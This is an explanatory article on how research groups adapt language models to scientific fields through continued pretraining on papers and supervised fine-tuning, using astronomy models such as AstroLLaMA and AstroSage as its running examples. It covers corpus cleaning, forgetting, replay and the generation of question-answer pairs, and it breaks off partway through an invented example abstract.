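# Training language models on scientific papers: continued pretraining, fine-tuning and what the models come to know

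## The two-stage recipe and what would count as domain knowledge

Since about 2019, research groups have taken language models trained on general text and trained them further on the papers of a single science. Astronomers, physicians, particle physicists and fusion researchers have built such models. The usual recipe has two stages. A group first trains an existing model on the field's papers, then trains it on questions paired with good answers. The resulting model writes like a specialist, but it is harder to establish whether it also knows what a specialist knows, and builders and critics disagree.

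A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words or single characters. Its developers fix the list of possible tokens in advance. LLaMA-2, the Meta model that astronomers first built on, has a list of 32,000 tokens, and the median astronomy abstract is 291 tokens long (*AstroLLaMA*, Nguyen, Ting and colleagues, 2023). Developers have some choice in how to split text. *Galactica* (Taylor, Kardas and colleagues, 2022) split every number into its digits, so that 737612.62 became nine tokens.

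In next-token training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token on the list as the possible continuation. The training program looks up which token really came next and computes a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token. It then shifts the model's weights, the billions of adjustable numbers inside it, so that the true token would have scored a little higher. Over a text of $N$ tokens the average loss is

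$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

Nothing in this sum separates fact from filler. The exponent in a physical law counts for as much as the word "the".

A base model has had only pretraining, and it simply continues text. Given a question, it may answer it or produce more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. An instruct model is a base model that developers have fine-tuned to follow instructions and converse.

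Continued pretraining (CPT) trains an existing model further on the texts of one field, using the same next-token procedure and loss as the original pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on example prompts paired with target answers. It also minimises the next-token loss, but usually with a mask over the prompt, so that only the answer tokens count. SFT can teach facts about the field as well as how to answer, because groups often generate their fine-tuning questions from papers. Radha, Meyerhofer and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications*, applied both stages to a model for fusion research and state that their study does not isolate the effect of either.

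### Why groups specialise a model

Specialist topics are rare in general training data. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a review of how models lose rare facts, explains that a fact's expected contribution to the weight updates is proportional to how often it occurs in the training text, and that updates from more common material tend to overwrite what the model learns from rare facts. During CPT, the field makes up most or all of the text, so its facts occur more often. But its stock phrases become more frequent too, so a measurement that appears in one paper is still rare compared with a phrase like "we present a sample of".

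Papers mention cost and privacy as often. *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2025) cites price and the confidentiality of patient data as obstacles to using commercial models in clinics. For astronomy, *Rethinking Domain Specialization for Open-Ended Scientific Reasoning in Astronomy Language Models* (Lama, Das and colleagues, 2026) mentions reproducibility and control over data. These are good reasons to run an open model on one's own machines, but they are not in themselves reasons to train it further, since an unadapted open model offers the same advantages.

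CPT can also add papers published after a model's original training text ends, but the resulting model has a cutoff too. For AstroSage-70B, the largest of the astronomy models, the astrophysics papers end in January 2024 (de Haan, Ting and colleagues, 2025, *AstroMLab 4*). A search system that gives the model relevant papers with each question can supply newer work without any training, so it is an alternative to CPT as well as a supplement.

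All of this assumes that the base model has not already learned the field. Jeong's group doubt that assumption for medicine. Developers of general models seldom disclose their training text, which may well include the same articles that a medical group later uses for CPT.

### From SciBERT to Prospero

*SciBERT* (Beltagy, Lo and Cohan, 2019) belongs to the early work that set the field's habits. It uses the design of BERT, a Google model that learns by guessing words hidden inside a sentence rather than the word that comes next. Beltagy, Lo and Cohan trained four versions on the full text of 1.14 million papers, most of them biomedical. Two versions continued from BERT's weights, and two started from scratch with a new vocabulary of scientific word pieces. After fine-tuning, SciBERT averaged 79.27 out of 100, against 77.16 for BERT, on a set of labelling tasks such as marking the chemicals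 named in a sentence or identifying why one paper cites another. Familiarity with scientific prose helps with these tasks, but they don't require any fact that is absent from the text at hand. SciBERT remains useful for that kind of work, and *Encoder Fine-tuning with Stochastic Sampling Outperforms Open-weight GPT in Astronomy Knowledge Extraction* (2025) builds on it.

A year after SciBERT, Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues (2020), in *Don't Stop Pretraining*, gave the practice its other common name, domain-adaptive pretraining. They continued training RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on biomedical papers, computer science papers, news and product reviews, and tested it on two classification tasks in each area. On one task, sorting citations by their purpose, the score rose from 63.0 to 75.4. They also ran a control that many later projects omitted, training the model on an irrelevant domain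 before the same task. It usually then did worse than RoBERTa without the extra pretraining, so the benefit came from using the field's own text rather than just more text. The paper defines a domain as "a distribution over language characterizing a given topic or genre", which covers both content and phrasing, and the control cannot show which of the two helped.

Galactica, which Meta released in November 2022, was the most ambitious attempt to make a scientific model from the literature. Taylor's team trained it from scratch on 106 billion tokens, 83% of them from some 48 million papers, and argued that such models can potentially "store, combine and reason about scientific knowledge". There was evidence that it stored knowledge, since it scored 68.2% on a probe of equations, against 49.0% for GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading model. Meta took down Galactica's public demo after three days. Users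 had found that it attributed nonexistent papers to real scientists, as Vice reported in *Facebook Pulls Its New AI for Science Because It's Broken and Terrible*. Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, tried it on subjects he knew and found the output wrong or biased in every case, although it "sounded right and authoritative".

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement, or an invented reference, that a model presents as fact. Joelle Pineau of Meta said a year later, in VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023), that Galactica hallucinated less than other models because of its scientific training, and that the public had expected a finished product. Even if she is right, a model that has learned more equations than others can still invent references.

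AstroLLaMA followed in 2023. It was LLaMA-2 trained further on more than 300,000 astronomy abstracts. Its successor, AstroLLaMA-Chat, added introductions, conclusions and sample dialogues to the training data (*AstroMLab 2*, 2024). For AstroSage-8B, the same community settled on CPT, then SFT, then averaging the result with Meta's own instruct model (*AstroMLab 3*, 2024). AstroSage-70B repeated this sequence in 2025 at almost nine times the size. Radha's group released its fusion model, Prospero, in October 2026. In the CPT stage, Los Alamos National Laboratory and NVIDIA trained it on about 17 billion tokens from 1.3 million documents, compared with 95 million tokens in AstroLLaMA's whole corpus.

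### Five tests and one fact

Much of the disagreement about "domain knowledge" arises because people use the term for different measurements. We can make the term clearer by taking one piece of astronomy and asking what a model would have to do to count as knowing it.

Most large galaxies have a black hole of millions or billions of solar masses at the centre. Its mass rises steeply with the velocity dispersion σ, the spread in the speeds of the stars in the galaxy's central bulge. Kormendy and Ho published a standard version of the relation in 2013, which *Broad line region echo from highly accreting intermediate-mass black hole candidate* (2025) quotes:

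$$M_{\rm BH} \approx 3.09\times 10^{8}\,M_\odot \left(\frac{\sigma}{200\ {\rm km/s}}\right)^{4.38}$$

Here $M_\odot$ is the mass of the Sun. A galaxy with σ = 200 km/s should have a black hole of about 309 million solar masses. Halving σ divides the mass by $2^{4.38}$, or about 21, giving 15 million solar masses. Real galaxies scatter around the line by roughly a factor of two.

The five tests, applied to this relation, are as follows.

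1. Prediction of the field's text. An abstract begins "The black hole mass correlates with the stellar velocity", and the model gives a high probability to "dispersion".
2. Recognition of a right answer. Asked which property of a galaxy's bulge best tracks the mass of its black hole, the model picks velocity dispersion from four options.
3. Recall of the fact in new wording. There are no options, and the question avoids the phrases of the papers: how could one estimate the weight of the black hole in a galaxy from the way its stars move? The model must answer closed-book, from its weights alone with no documents supplied.
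4. Use of the fact in a problem. The stars of a galaxy have a dispersion of 100 km/s; how wide is the event horizon of its black hole? The model has to see that the relation applies, get 15 million solar masses from it, and put that into the formula for the Schwarzschild radius, $2GM/c^2$, which gives a radius of some 44 million kilometres.
5. Awareness of what is not known. Asked for the exponent in the host galaxies of quasars, the model should reply that current data do not fix it.

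A model can predict text well just by learning which words tend to appear together. "Dispersion" follows "stellar velocity" in many papers that never mention black holes. The exponent takes up perhaps four tokens in an abstract of 291, so a model can get it wrong every time with little effect on its average loss. Badhe and colleagues add that when a fact is rare, a model can often lower its loss by predicting a common, generic continuation that is false. When better prediction does help with other tasks, the gains are uneven. Gururangan and colleagues found that CPT on biomedical papers cut the loss on such papers from 1.32 to 0.99. The resulting model gained 2.3 points at classifying relations between chemicals and proteins, but only 0.4 at labelling the parts of a medical abstract.

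Recognizing an answer is easier than recalling it because a multiple-choice question already contains the answer. A model that could not produce "velocity dispersion" unprompted may still choose it over "metallicity" or "dust content" because it fits the sentence better, and random guessing among four options is right a quarter of the time. For this reason, Radha and colleagues included only one multiple-choice question among the 250 in their fusion benchmark.

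To use a fact it has recalled, a model must also know which version of the fact applies. *2D Surface Brightness Modelling of Large 2MASS Galaxies II* (2025) lists three published exponents for the relation between black hole mass and velocity dispersion (σ), 4.38, 4.80 and 5.45, which agree within their errors. Graham (2026), in *Galaxy morphology dependent (black hole mass)-(velocity dispersion) relations*, argues that using a single exponent is a mistake. Across 137 galaxies, Graham finds a slope of 2.5 to 3.1 for dust-poor lenticular galaxies (discs without spiral arms), the familiar 4 to 5 for dustier ones, and 7.8 for massive ellipticals. Doubling σ then multiplies the mass by anything from about 6 to about 220, depending on the kind of galaxy. A model that has memorised "4.38" passes the recall test but, if Graham is right, will badly misjudge black hole masses in massive ellipticals,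 even if its arithmetic is correct.

A model that can use the formula will also return a mass for any σ it receives, even where nobody knows whether the formula holds. By contrast, *Quiescent Host Galaxies of Extended Quasars Revealed by Spectrophotometric Decomposition* (2026) gives no slope for its quasar sample, because simulations showed that measurement errors could hide the relation even if it existed. At the low-mass end, the evidence conflicts. Graham's dust-poor galaxies suggest that the relation flattens there, whereas *The Intermediate-Mass Black Hole Reverberation Mapping Project* (2026) finds a smooth continuation in galaxies with actively feeding black holes, and no support for the strong flattening that some theories of black hole origins predict. The samples differ, so both may be correct. An expert would report the disagreement, but a model whose papers end in January 2024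 has not encountered the 2026 result.

In the literature that Badhe and colleagues survey, the typical failure on awareness is to give a fluent false answer instead of admitting uncertainty. They also describe the opposite failure, in which fine-tuning that penalises errors can teach a model to hedge on obscure questions whose answers it has stored. A fair test therefore has to mix answerable and unanswerable questions, because a model could pass a test made up only of unanswerable ones by always declining.

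The five are ordered by difficulty for the examiner's purposes, but not every model masters them in that order. A strong general model might easily solve the event-horizon problem and still predict the phrasing of astronomy abstracts less accurately than AstroLLaMA does.

### What the two sides claim

Model builders cite test scores as evidence of domain knowledge. AstroSage-70B answered 89.0% of 3,846 multiple-choice astronomy questions correctly, compared with 82.5% for Llama 3.1 70B and 89.4% for GPT-5.2, a far more expensive general model from late 2025. Prospero scored 10.7 percentage points higher than its base model on written answers and improved on every type of question. Gains of that size are hard to attribute to writing style, especially when a computer-algebra system helps check the derivations. Nguyen and colleagues made a stronger claim on less evidence, crediting AstroLLaMA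 with "a deep understanding of astronomical concepts" after reading its completions of abstracts. They concede that the model invents numbers, and suggest this is probably because training aimed at better prediction, not accuracy.

Critics suspect that much of what these models acquire is the way a field writes. Their best evidence comes from paired comparisons, which test a specialised model against the exact model it was trained from, under equal conditions. Jeong and colleagues compared ten medical models with their base models in this way. On questions about clinical notes, with three worked examples in the prompt, the medical model beat its base model in 26.7% of cases and did significantly worse in 56.7%. Lama and colleagues warn that, in grading, a specialised model's vocabulary can bring its answer closer to the reference solution without making it correct. *LitBench* (2026), which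 covers tasks such as writing an introduction from an abstract, found that continued pretraining before fine-tuning improved results, but judged the improvement not worth the computation.

The camps overlap more than this suggests. De Haan and Ting, who led the work on AstroSage-70B, also co-wrote the Lama study, in which that model scored 0.33 out of 1 on olympiad problems while GPT-5.5 scored 0.71. That gap is weak evidence about the effect of CPT, as the study points out, because AstroSage is based on a 2024 model and nobody has yet given the strongest current models the same training.

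## Continued pretraining on abstracts and papers

Before a group can train a model on its field's papers, it has to turn them into plain text. Much of a physics paper's content is in equations and tables rather than prose. ArXiv, the free server where physicists and astronomers post their papers, usually offers both the finished PDF and the LaTeX source, the typesetting code the authors wrote.

### From archive to training text

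The LaTeX source preserves formulas exactly, and bulk copies are easy to get. *YuLan* (2024), a report on a general language model, describes downloading all of arXiv's LaTeX files from 1990 to March 2023 through arXiv's bulk service on Amazon's servers. Cleaning the files is harder. A paper may consist of several files that refer to one another, and authors invent their own shorthand. For example, an astronomer can define `\mbh` at the top of a file as shorthand for the black hole mass symbol and use it throughout the paper. If a cleaning script drops the definition, the remaining text no longer shows what `\mbh` stands for.

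*ArXiv-to-Model* (Gupta, 2026) documents the whole process for a model with 1.36 billion weights. Gupta trained the model from scratch, but the corpus work is the same as for CPT. The pipeline kept papers in mathematics, computer science, statistics and theoretical physics from after 2000. It dropped papers that were withdrawn, had fewer than 2,000 characters of body text or were not recognised as English by a language detector. It then checked each archive for damage, joined the source files and removed figures, references and formatting commands while keeping the mathematics.

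Each of these steps can lose good papers. When Gupta applied the language detector too early, it rejected valid English papers because they contained so many symbols. Unusual file layouts caused extraction to fail. Small changes to the rules greatly changed the amount of usable text, although Gupta does not count how many papers each rule removed. About 80 gigabytes of clean arXiv text remained. Gupta weighted this text double and added 50 gigabytes of mathematical web pages, which brought the corpus to 52.18 billion tokens.

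The developers of the second-generation AstroLLaMA models began with LaTeX source but switched to optical character recognition (OCR) because, as *AstroMLab 2* reports, some of their cleaning methods had left text of poor quality. They ran Nougat, a program that converts page images into text and formulas, on the PDFs of all arXiv astronomy papers up to January 2024. OCR avoids the problem of private LaTeX shorthand, which doesn't appear on the finished page, but it makes other mistakes and sometimes repeats text. For AstroSage-70B, de Haan and colleagues had to add rules that delete such repetitions. For Galactica, Taylor and colleagues extracted the text from PDFs and took the mathematics from the LaTeX source.

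A language model can help find the damage that remains. De Haan, Ting and colleagues (2024) did this for AstroSage-8B in *Achieving GPT-4o Level Performance in Astronomy*. They split the corpus into paragraphs and computed the perplexity of each, the exponential of the average loss per token. Ordinary prose scores low, but the worst paragraphs scored around $10^{12}$, meaning that the model gave the true tokens a typical probability of one in a trillion. After looking at examples, they set a threshold by hand and removed the worst 2% of the text. Most of what such a filter catches is rubbish, but the team notes that it also catches tables, where many papers' measurements appear.

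Training text can contain duplicates because authors post revised versions of their papers. A model that trains on three versions of a paper has in effect trained on it three times. De Haan's team kept only the latest version. Gupta removed exact copies by comparing a short numerical fingerprint of each text, and near-copies by measuring similarity. Duplicates also make tests less reliable, because a copy of a paper set aside for evaluation may be in the training text. For a related reason, de Haan's team left out the review articles from which their multiple-choice questions came.

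### What an abstract leaves out

Abstracts are the easiest text to obtain. They are short, clean paragraphs with little mathematics, and arXiv distributes them as a single file. Nguyen and colleagues built a usable corpus from the abstracts of 326,238 astronomy papers, dated April 1992 to July 2023, with almost no cleaning.

Abstracts also make up a tiny part of the literature's text. In Galactica's corpus, 2 million arXiv papers supplied 35 billion tokens, or about 17,500 per paper. The corpus also included 21 million abstracts from the medical database PubMed, which supplied 5 billion tokens, or about 240 per abstract. Nguyen's group estimated that using the full LaTeX sources would multiply its token count by about a hundred.

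A model can learn things from the body of a paper that the abstract leaves out. For example, an abstract may state the slope of the relation between black hole mass and velocity dispersion. The body defines the dispersion (the spread of stellar speeds within a given distance of the galaxy's centre), explains how the observers corrected for the galaxy's rotation, lists the galaxies they excluded, and derives or justifies the formula they fitted. Training on abstracts alone exposes a model to the result many times but almost never to the reasoning. Abstracts also have to present the work as a success, so they seldom mention fits that did not converge or samples that turned out to be too small. Full papers mention more of these failures, but they too are accounts of what worked, and many failed attempts never reach arXiv.

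Training text can also fall between abstracts and full papers. The introductions and conclusions in AstroLLaMA-Chat's training text explain why a question matters and define some terms, but they skip the methods. *AstroMLab 2*, from the same community, also tested machine-written summaries. Two small general models condensed each paper to between 1,000 and 4,000 tokens, so that details from the middle of the paper could enter the training text for about the same compute. Models with 8 billion weights scored almost the same on multiple-choice questions after training on either kind of text, with 72.3% for summaries and 71.9% for the sections, against 72.0% for the base model. Even a larger gap would have been hard to interpret, because the summaries came from OCR and the sections from LaTeX cleaning that the team had found inadequate.

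AstroSage-8B was trained on full papers. Its corpus had about 250,000 preprints from 2007 to 2024 in astrophysics, general relativity and quantum cosmology, along with nearly 30,000 Wikipedia articles and about 800 textbooks. The textbooks are few but may be important, because they define terms and work through derivations that papers take for granted. The corpus covered fewer papers than AstroLLaMA's but was about 35 times as large, at 3.3 billion tokens. No published experiment compares astronomy models that differ only in whether they were trained on abstracts or full papers, so the benefit of the extra text is still inferred from models that also differ in other ways.

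### The training run

A program joins the cleaned documents end to end, with markers between them, and cuts the result into sequences of equal length. AstroLLaMA's sequences were 512 tokens long and the median abstract has 291, so the cuts split many abstracts, and the model had to predict the second part without seeing the first. Short sequences are a bigger problem for full papers. At 512 tokens, a paper of 13,000 tokens breaks into about 26 pieces, and a model reading the twentieth piece can't see the definition of a symbol in the second. AstroSage-8B used sequences of 8,192 tokens, which can hold more than half of such a paper. Memory limits sequence length. Gupta's model could in principle handle 4,096 tokens at a time, but he trained it on 768 to make better use of two GPUs.

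The model reads a batch of sequences, and the training program computes the average next-token loss over them, exactly as in the original pretraining. It then changes the weights by

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t\, P_t\, g_t .$$

Here $\theta_t$ stands for all the weights after $t$ updates, and $g_t$ is the gradient, the direction in which the loss on this batch rises fastest. $P_t$ is a rescaling that the optimiser, usually AdamW, computes from earlier gradients. The learning rate $\eta_t$ sets the size of the step.

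Training programs do not hold the learning rate constant from the start. The optimiser has no earlier gradients to go by at first, and a large step could damage weights that already work well. AstroLLaMA's rate therefore rose in a straight line over the first 10% of the updates, to a peak of $3\times10^{-4}$. It then fell along half a cosine wave,

$$\eta_t = \eta_{\min} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\eta_{\max}-\eta_{\min})\left(1+\cos\frac{\pi t}{T}\right),$$

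where $t$ now counts from the peak and $T$ is the number of updates left. It ended at a tenth of the peak. The small steps at the end let the weights settle instead of jumping about with each new batch.

The right peak learning rate is hard to find, as AstroSage-8B shows. De Haan's team trained it on Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that limits large jobs to 12 hours. To finish in time, they spread the work over 1,472 processors, each with three sequences. With those settings, one update covered about 36 million tokens, so two passes over the corpus allowed only about 180 updates. AstroLLaMA, with 32 short sequences in a batch, had about 14,000. With so few updates, each had to change the model a lot. In early runs, the model learned too little when the peak was low, and when it was high the gradients exploded, which ruins a model within a few updates. The team chose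 the highest rate that still converged, and they suggest that a longer run on fewer processors would have done better. For AstroSage-70B they lengthened the warm-up to 0.15 of a pass, but they still had to adjust the rate by hand several times early on.

The number of passes is another compromise. A model may need more than one pass to learn a fact that occurs only once in the training text, but after many passes it starts to memorise the text word for word, and its loss on unseen text from the same field rises. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), from the company DatologyAI, found that this happened after roughly 5 passes for models of 1 billion weights trained on 300 million tokens of chemistry, mathematical proofs or music notation. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) reports that its models tolerated 64 passes. The astronomers used far fewer passes than either figure,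 but neither is a general rule, because the models and texts differed.

| Model | Base model | Text | New tokens per pass | Passes | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AstroLLaMA | LLaMA-2, 7B | 80% of 326,238 abstracts | 77 million | nearly 3 | four A100 GPUs |
| AstroSage-8B | Llama 3.1, 8B | about 250,000 preprints, Wikipedia articles, textbooks | 3.3 billion | 2 | 14,872 GPU-hours |
| AstroSage-70B | Llama 3.1, 70B | the same corpus with further cleaning, plus general web text | similar, plus the web text | 2.5 | about 168,000 GPU-hours |

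AstroSage-70B's training loss fell steadily, with no sudden drop at the start of a new pass through the data, and the team took this as a sign that the model was not memorising. This is reasonable evidence, though loss on papers held out from training would be a more direct check.

Computing time rises steeply with the size of the model. In *AstroMLab 2*, one pass on Nvidia A100s took about 32 GPU-hours for a model with 8 billion weights and about 2,000 for one with 70 billion. AstroSage-70B, trained on far more text and on slower AMD processors, took 168,000 processor-hours, or about three and a half days on 2,048 processors. That is within reach of a group with time on a national supercomputer, but not of most university departments.

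The new text is very small compared with the base models' original training data. LLaMA-2 had trained on 2 trillion tokens, so AstroLLaMA's 77 million add one new token for every 26,000 old ones, or 0.004%. Counting repeats, the figure is only 0.01%. Meta gives about 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3.1, so AstroSage-8B's corpus is 0.02% of that, or one token for every 4,500. If Meta had mixed so little astronomy into the original training, the effect would hardly have been visible. It is visible in CPT because the astronomy comes last and, for a while, the model trains on nothing else. This also causes the forgetting described below. Some of these papers may already have been in the base models' training data.

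### LoRA and full training

Nguyen and colleagues trained AstroLLaMA on four GPUs with 40 gigabytes of memory each. Ordinary training with AdamW stores each weight, its gradient and two running averages. In a common set-up this takes 16 bytes per weight, or about 107 gigabytes for LLaMA-2's 6.7 billion weights, before the GPUs load any text. The team avoided this with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices.

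Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices. Suppose that $W$ is one of them, with $d$ rows and $k$ columns. LoRA replaces it with

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA ,$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, and the rank $r$ is a small number such as 8. The constant $\alpha$, which was 32 for AstroLLaMA, sets how strongly the addition counts. $B$ starts at zero, so the model at first behaves exactly as before, and training then changes only $A$ and $B$. In a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, full training adjusts 16.8 million weights. LoRA with rank 8 adjusts 65,536, or 0.4% as many. Because the original weights do not change, the group could also store them in a coarse 4-bit form that takes up less than 4 gigabytes.

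In exchange for this saving, LoRA can change how a matrix acts only along a few directions, because the product $BA$ has rank at most $r$. A shift in vocabulary and tone probably fits within this limit, since it applies to nearly every sentence in the same way. It is less clear that hundreds of thousands of separate findings would fit. Nguyen's group did not train a full version on the same abstracts, so we can't tell from AstroLLaMA whether they do. In both AstroSage models, all the weights were trained.

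A model can also forget when its original weights are fixed. Removing the added matrices restores the base model, but while they are attached, the model computes with the sum of the original weights and these matrices, which can disturb old abilities as well as create new ones. *AstroMLab 2* later showed that AstroLLaMA in fact did worse than LLaMA-2 on astronomy questions.

### How a model forgets, and what replay does

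A language model uses the same weights for astronomy, cookery and French, but the loss in CPT covers only the new text. An update that improves the prediction of abstracts can therefore damage the model's knowledge of European capitals without raising the loss. When this forgetting is severe, it is called catastrophic forgetting.

An early experiment with arXiv abstracts shows that continued pretraining can cause severe forgetting, and that this forgetting is easy to measure wrongly. Ploner, Wiland and colleagues (2024), in *LM-Pub-Quiz*, trained BERT, the model behind SciBERT, on abstracts from ten arXiv subjects, mostly in physics, two subjects at a time. After each stage they gave it two tests of general facts. In the harder test, BERT filled a blank with any of its 30,000 or so tokens. In the easier one, it ranked complete sentences that differed only in the answer, as in a multiple-choice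 question. BERT began with 31.3% correct on the blanks and 40.5% on the ranking. By the last stage reported, it kept about 4% of its original score on the blanks and 39% of its original score on the ranking.

The wrong answers explain most of the difference. For the blank in "The native language of Marie Curie is ___", the retrained BERT predicted "considered", "discussed" and "presented", which are verbs typical of scientific abstracts. Retraining had changed the kind of word the model predicted, and a test that accepts any word counted this as lost knowledge. When every option was a language, much less knowledge appeared to be lost. Still, a fall to 39% is a large loss when guessing would score about 10%.

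The experiment was harsh, with a small model, up to 30 passes over some 20,000 abstracts per stage, and no general text. Ploner and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, more gently, with a single pass over about 249 million tokens of arXiv abstracts at a fifth of that experiment's learning rate. GPT-2 became better at ranking scientific facts, so abstracts can add factual knowledge as well as style, at least in a small model that had little of it. The model, the schedule and the number of passes all differed between the two experiments, so it is impossible to tell which difference protected GPT-2.

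The learning rate is a likely cause of forgetting. In *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), researchers trained tiny models of 6 million weights on English and then on Spanish, always stopping at the same Spanish loss. Models trained with a lower learning rate forgot less English but needed more computing time. The experiments also suggest that if some of the English text were mixed in with the Spanish, a model could learn Spanish quickly at a high rate without the usual forgetting.

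That mixing is replay. If a share $\rho$ of each batch comes from general text, training in effect minimises

$$L = (1-\rho)\,L_{\text{field}} + \rho\,L_{\text{general}} ,$$

so an update that harms general text now carries a cost. AstroSage-70B had replay where the 8B model had not. De Haan and colleagues added random samples from FineWeb, a public collection of web pages, and drew new samples for each pass. Their description of the run does not give the share, and they did not train a version without replay, so how much it helped is unknown.

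The share of replay matters because, on a fixed budget, every replayed token replaces one from the field. Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Replay on Demand*, measured this trade-off in models of 4 to 35 billion weights adapted to legal text and to German. More replay reduced forgetting but slowed learning. The models forgot some kinds of general text badly during CPT and others hardly at all, yet a fixed mixture replays both equally. In the German experiment, the categories that a model forgot most without replay were still the ones it forgot most with 17% or 32% replay.

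Their alternative lets the two kinds of text compete for places in each batch. Every candidate $x$ gets a score, the difference between two losses:

$$\text{score}(x) = \ell_{\text{current}}(x) - \ell_{\text{reference}}(x).$$

For general text, the reference is the model before continued pretraining, so the score measures how much the model has forgotten. For text from the field, the reference is a specialist model the group has already trained without replay, so the score measures how much is left to learn. The program trains on the highest-scoring half. At the start the model has forgotten nothing, so text from the field fills the batches. General text enters as its scores rise, and in the German run it ended up with a 24% share, which nobody had set beforehand.

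On legal text, this cut forgetting by 43% compared with a fixed 10% share, for the same progress in the new field. The increase in loss on general text fell from 0.125 to 0.071, and the drop in scores on general multiple-choice tests fell from 6.7 to 4.9 points. The method takes substantial extra compute, because it requires fully training a specialist model before the real run can begin and scoring twice as much text. The best results came with NVIDIA's Nemotron, whose original training data were available for replay. Qwen's data are not public, so Thede and colleagues used Nemotron's data as a substitute, and the advantage on the general tests shrank. Astronomers who build on Llama face the same problem, since Meta has not released its training data and they use FineWeb instead.

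DatologyAI's researchers argue that replay reduces forgetting without addressing its cause. In *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, they mixed small amounts of specialist text into the original pretraining data, then trained on the same text again at the end. These models learned the field better and forgot less than models trained on the specialist text only at the end, whatever the amount of replay. A model that had already gone through the specialist text 33 times during pretraining, where it made up 5% of the data, overfitted less in the final stage than one training on it for the first time. Few scientific groups can use this method, since they start from models that others have pretrained. The gain was also smallest for chemistry, where the final loss fell by 0.8%, against 2.0% for music notation. The researchers attribute this to chemistry text being more similar to ordinary web text, which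 may also be true of much astronomy text.

### Choosing which text to train on

All the astronomy runs treated their corpora as uniform once the cleaning was over: each paragraph that survived had the same claim on the model's attention. Wang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *OPUS*, tested whether a program can do better by choosing at every step. It takes a pool of candidate sequences and estimates, for each candidate $z$, how much an update on it would help elsewhere:

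$$U(z) \approx \eta\,\langle u_z,\, g_{\text{proxy}}\rangle - \eta^2\,\langle u_z,\, G\rangle .$$

The vector $u_z$ is the update that the optimiser would make for $z$ alone, and $g_{\text{proxy}}$ is the gradient on a small set of text that represents what the model should become good at. Their inner product is large when learning from $z$ also lowers the loss on that set. $G$ is the sum of the updates from sequences already chosen, so the second term lowers the score of a sequence that would only repeat their effect. The program then samples sequences at random, with higher probability for those with higher scores. Always taking the highest-scoring sequences worked less well, probably because the estimates are noisy.

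Wang's group applied this to Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model from Alibaba, using 3 billion tokens from SciencePedia, a science encyclopedia. On two collections of science problems, the model trained on 0.5 billion selected tokens did better than one trained on all 3 billion in the ordinary way. This implies that much of an ordinary CPT corpus contributes little. When the group trained GPT-2 XL from scratch, the selection added only 4.7% to the computation.

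It is uncertain how far this carries over to research papers, which report findings to colleagues who already know the background instead of explaining it as an encyclopedia does. The result also depends on the proxy text. In the GPT-2 XL experiments, random selection averaged 40.3% over ten general tests. OPUS reached 41.0% with an ordinary proxy and 41.8% when Wang and colleagues built the proxy from training documents that resembled the test questions. About half of the improvement came from steering the model towards the tests. An astronomy group could steer its model towards derivations or definitions in the same way, but it would first have to decide which of these it wants the model to learn, and next-token loss averaged over a whole corpus would not help it decide.

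## Supervised fine-tuning and model merging

After continued pretraining, a model is still a base model and might not answer a question. Supervised fine-tuning trains it on many prompts paired with responses so that it learns to answer.

### The format and the loss

A training example usually has a system prompt that sets the model's role, a user prompt with the question, and the answer. A chat template joins them into one text, with special tokens marking where each part begins and ends. The model card for AstroSage-70B, AstroMLab's *AstroSage-70B-20251009* (2025), gives a sample in which the system prompt describes the model as an expert in astronomy and the user asks it to explain the ISW effect, a slight change in the energy of the universe's oldest light as it crosses very large structures.

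Training then works as in CPT, except that a mask $m_t$ determines which tokens count:

$$L_{\rm SFT} = -\frac{\sum_t m_t \,\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})}{\sum_t m_t}.$$

The mask is 1 for answer tokens and 0 for prompt tokens. If it were 1 everywhere, the loss would be the same as the CPT loss. The probability of each answer token still depends on all the text before it, including the prompt, but the model is not trained to predict the prompt. The mask is normally 1 for the token that ends the answer too, so the model learns when to stop.

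The model learns little from a fact that appears only in a question, because the loss covers only the answer. If the question is "Why do some dwarf galaxies have unusually light black holes?", the loss covers the explanation but not the claim that such galaxies exist.

It is unclear how much the mask matters in practice. In *StatLLaMA*, a study of small models for statistics, Zeng and Huang (2026) trained two versions on the same data for three passes, one with the mask and one without. On 287 statistics exam questions, the version without the mask got one more right. It did 2.4 points better on school mathematics problems and 3.3 points worse on school science questions.

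SFT losses also tend to be low. AstroSage-70B's SFT loss fell below 0.6, lower than its loss at the end of CPT. De Haan and colleagues think this is because answers are easier to predict than papers, so the lower loss does not mean that the model learned more during SFT.

### How another model writes the questions

Astronomers can't write millions of questions by hand, so they have a language model write them from papers. De Haan (2024) developed a procedure for this to train *cosmosage*, a cosmology assistant with 7 billion weights, and it was later reused for the AstroSage models. He cut the papers into passages of 1,800 characters, each overlapping the next by 600. He gave each passage, with the paper's title and a short summary, to an open model with 34 billion weights and told it to write questions and answers that made sense without the passage. The program also added one of 20 further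 instructions at random, such as a request for what-if questions, to vary the pairs.

A second model, Mixtral, then graded each answer against the passage. The program kept answers that scored 90% or more. For the others, Mixtral rewrote the answer and graded the new version, and the program discarded the pair if that also scored below 90%. De Haan used a second model because language models overrate their own work, but Mixtral graded its own answers in this last step. The whole process took about 500 GPU-hours and left 1.3 million pairs.

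An invented abstract shows what can go right and wrong:

> We measure stellar velocity dispersions in 24 dwarf galaxies with active black holes. In 21 of them, the black hole mass agrees with the relation for larger galaxies. The other three, all in the Virgo cluster, have black holes with about a tenth of the mass the relation predicts. We suggest that these galaxies lost their gas early.

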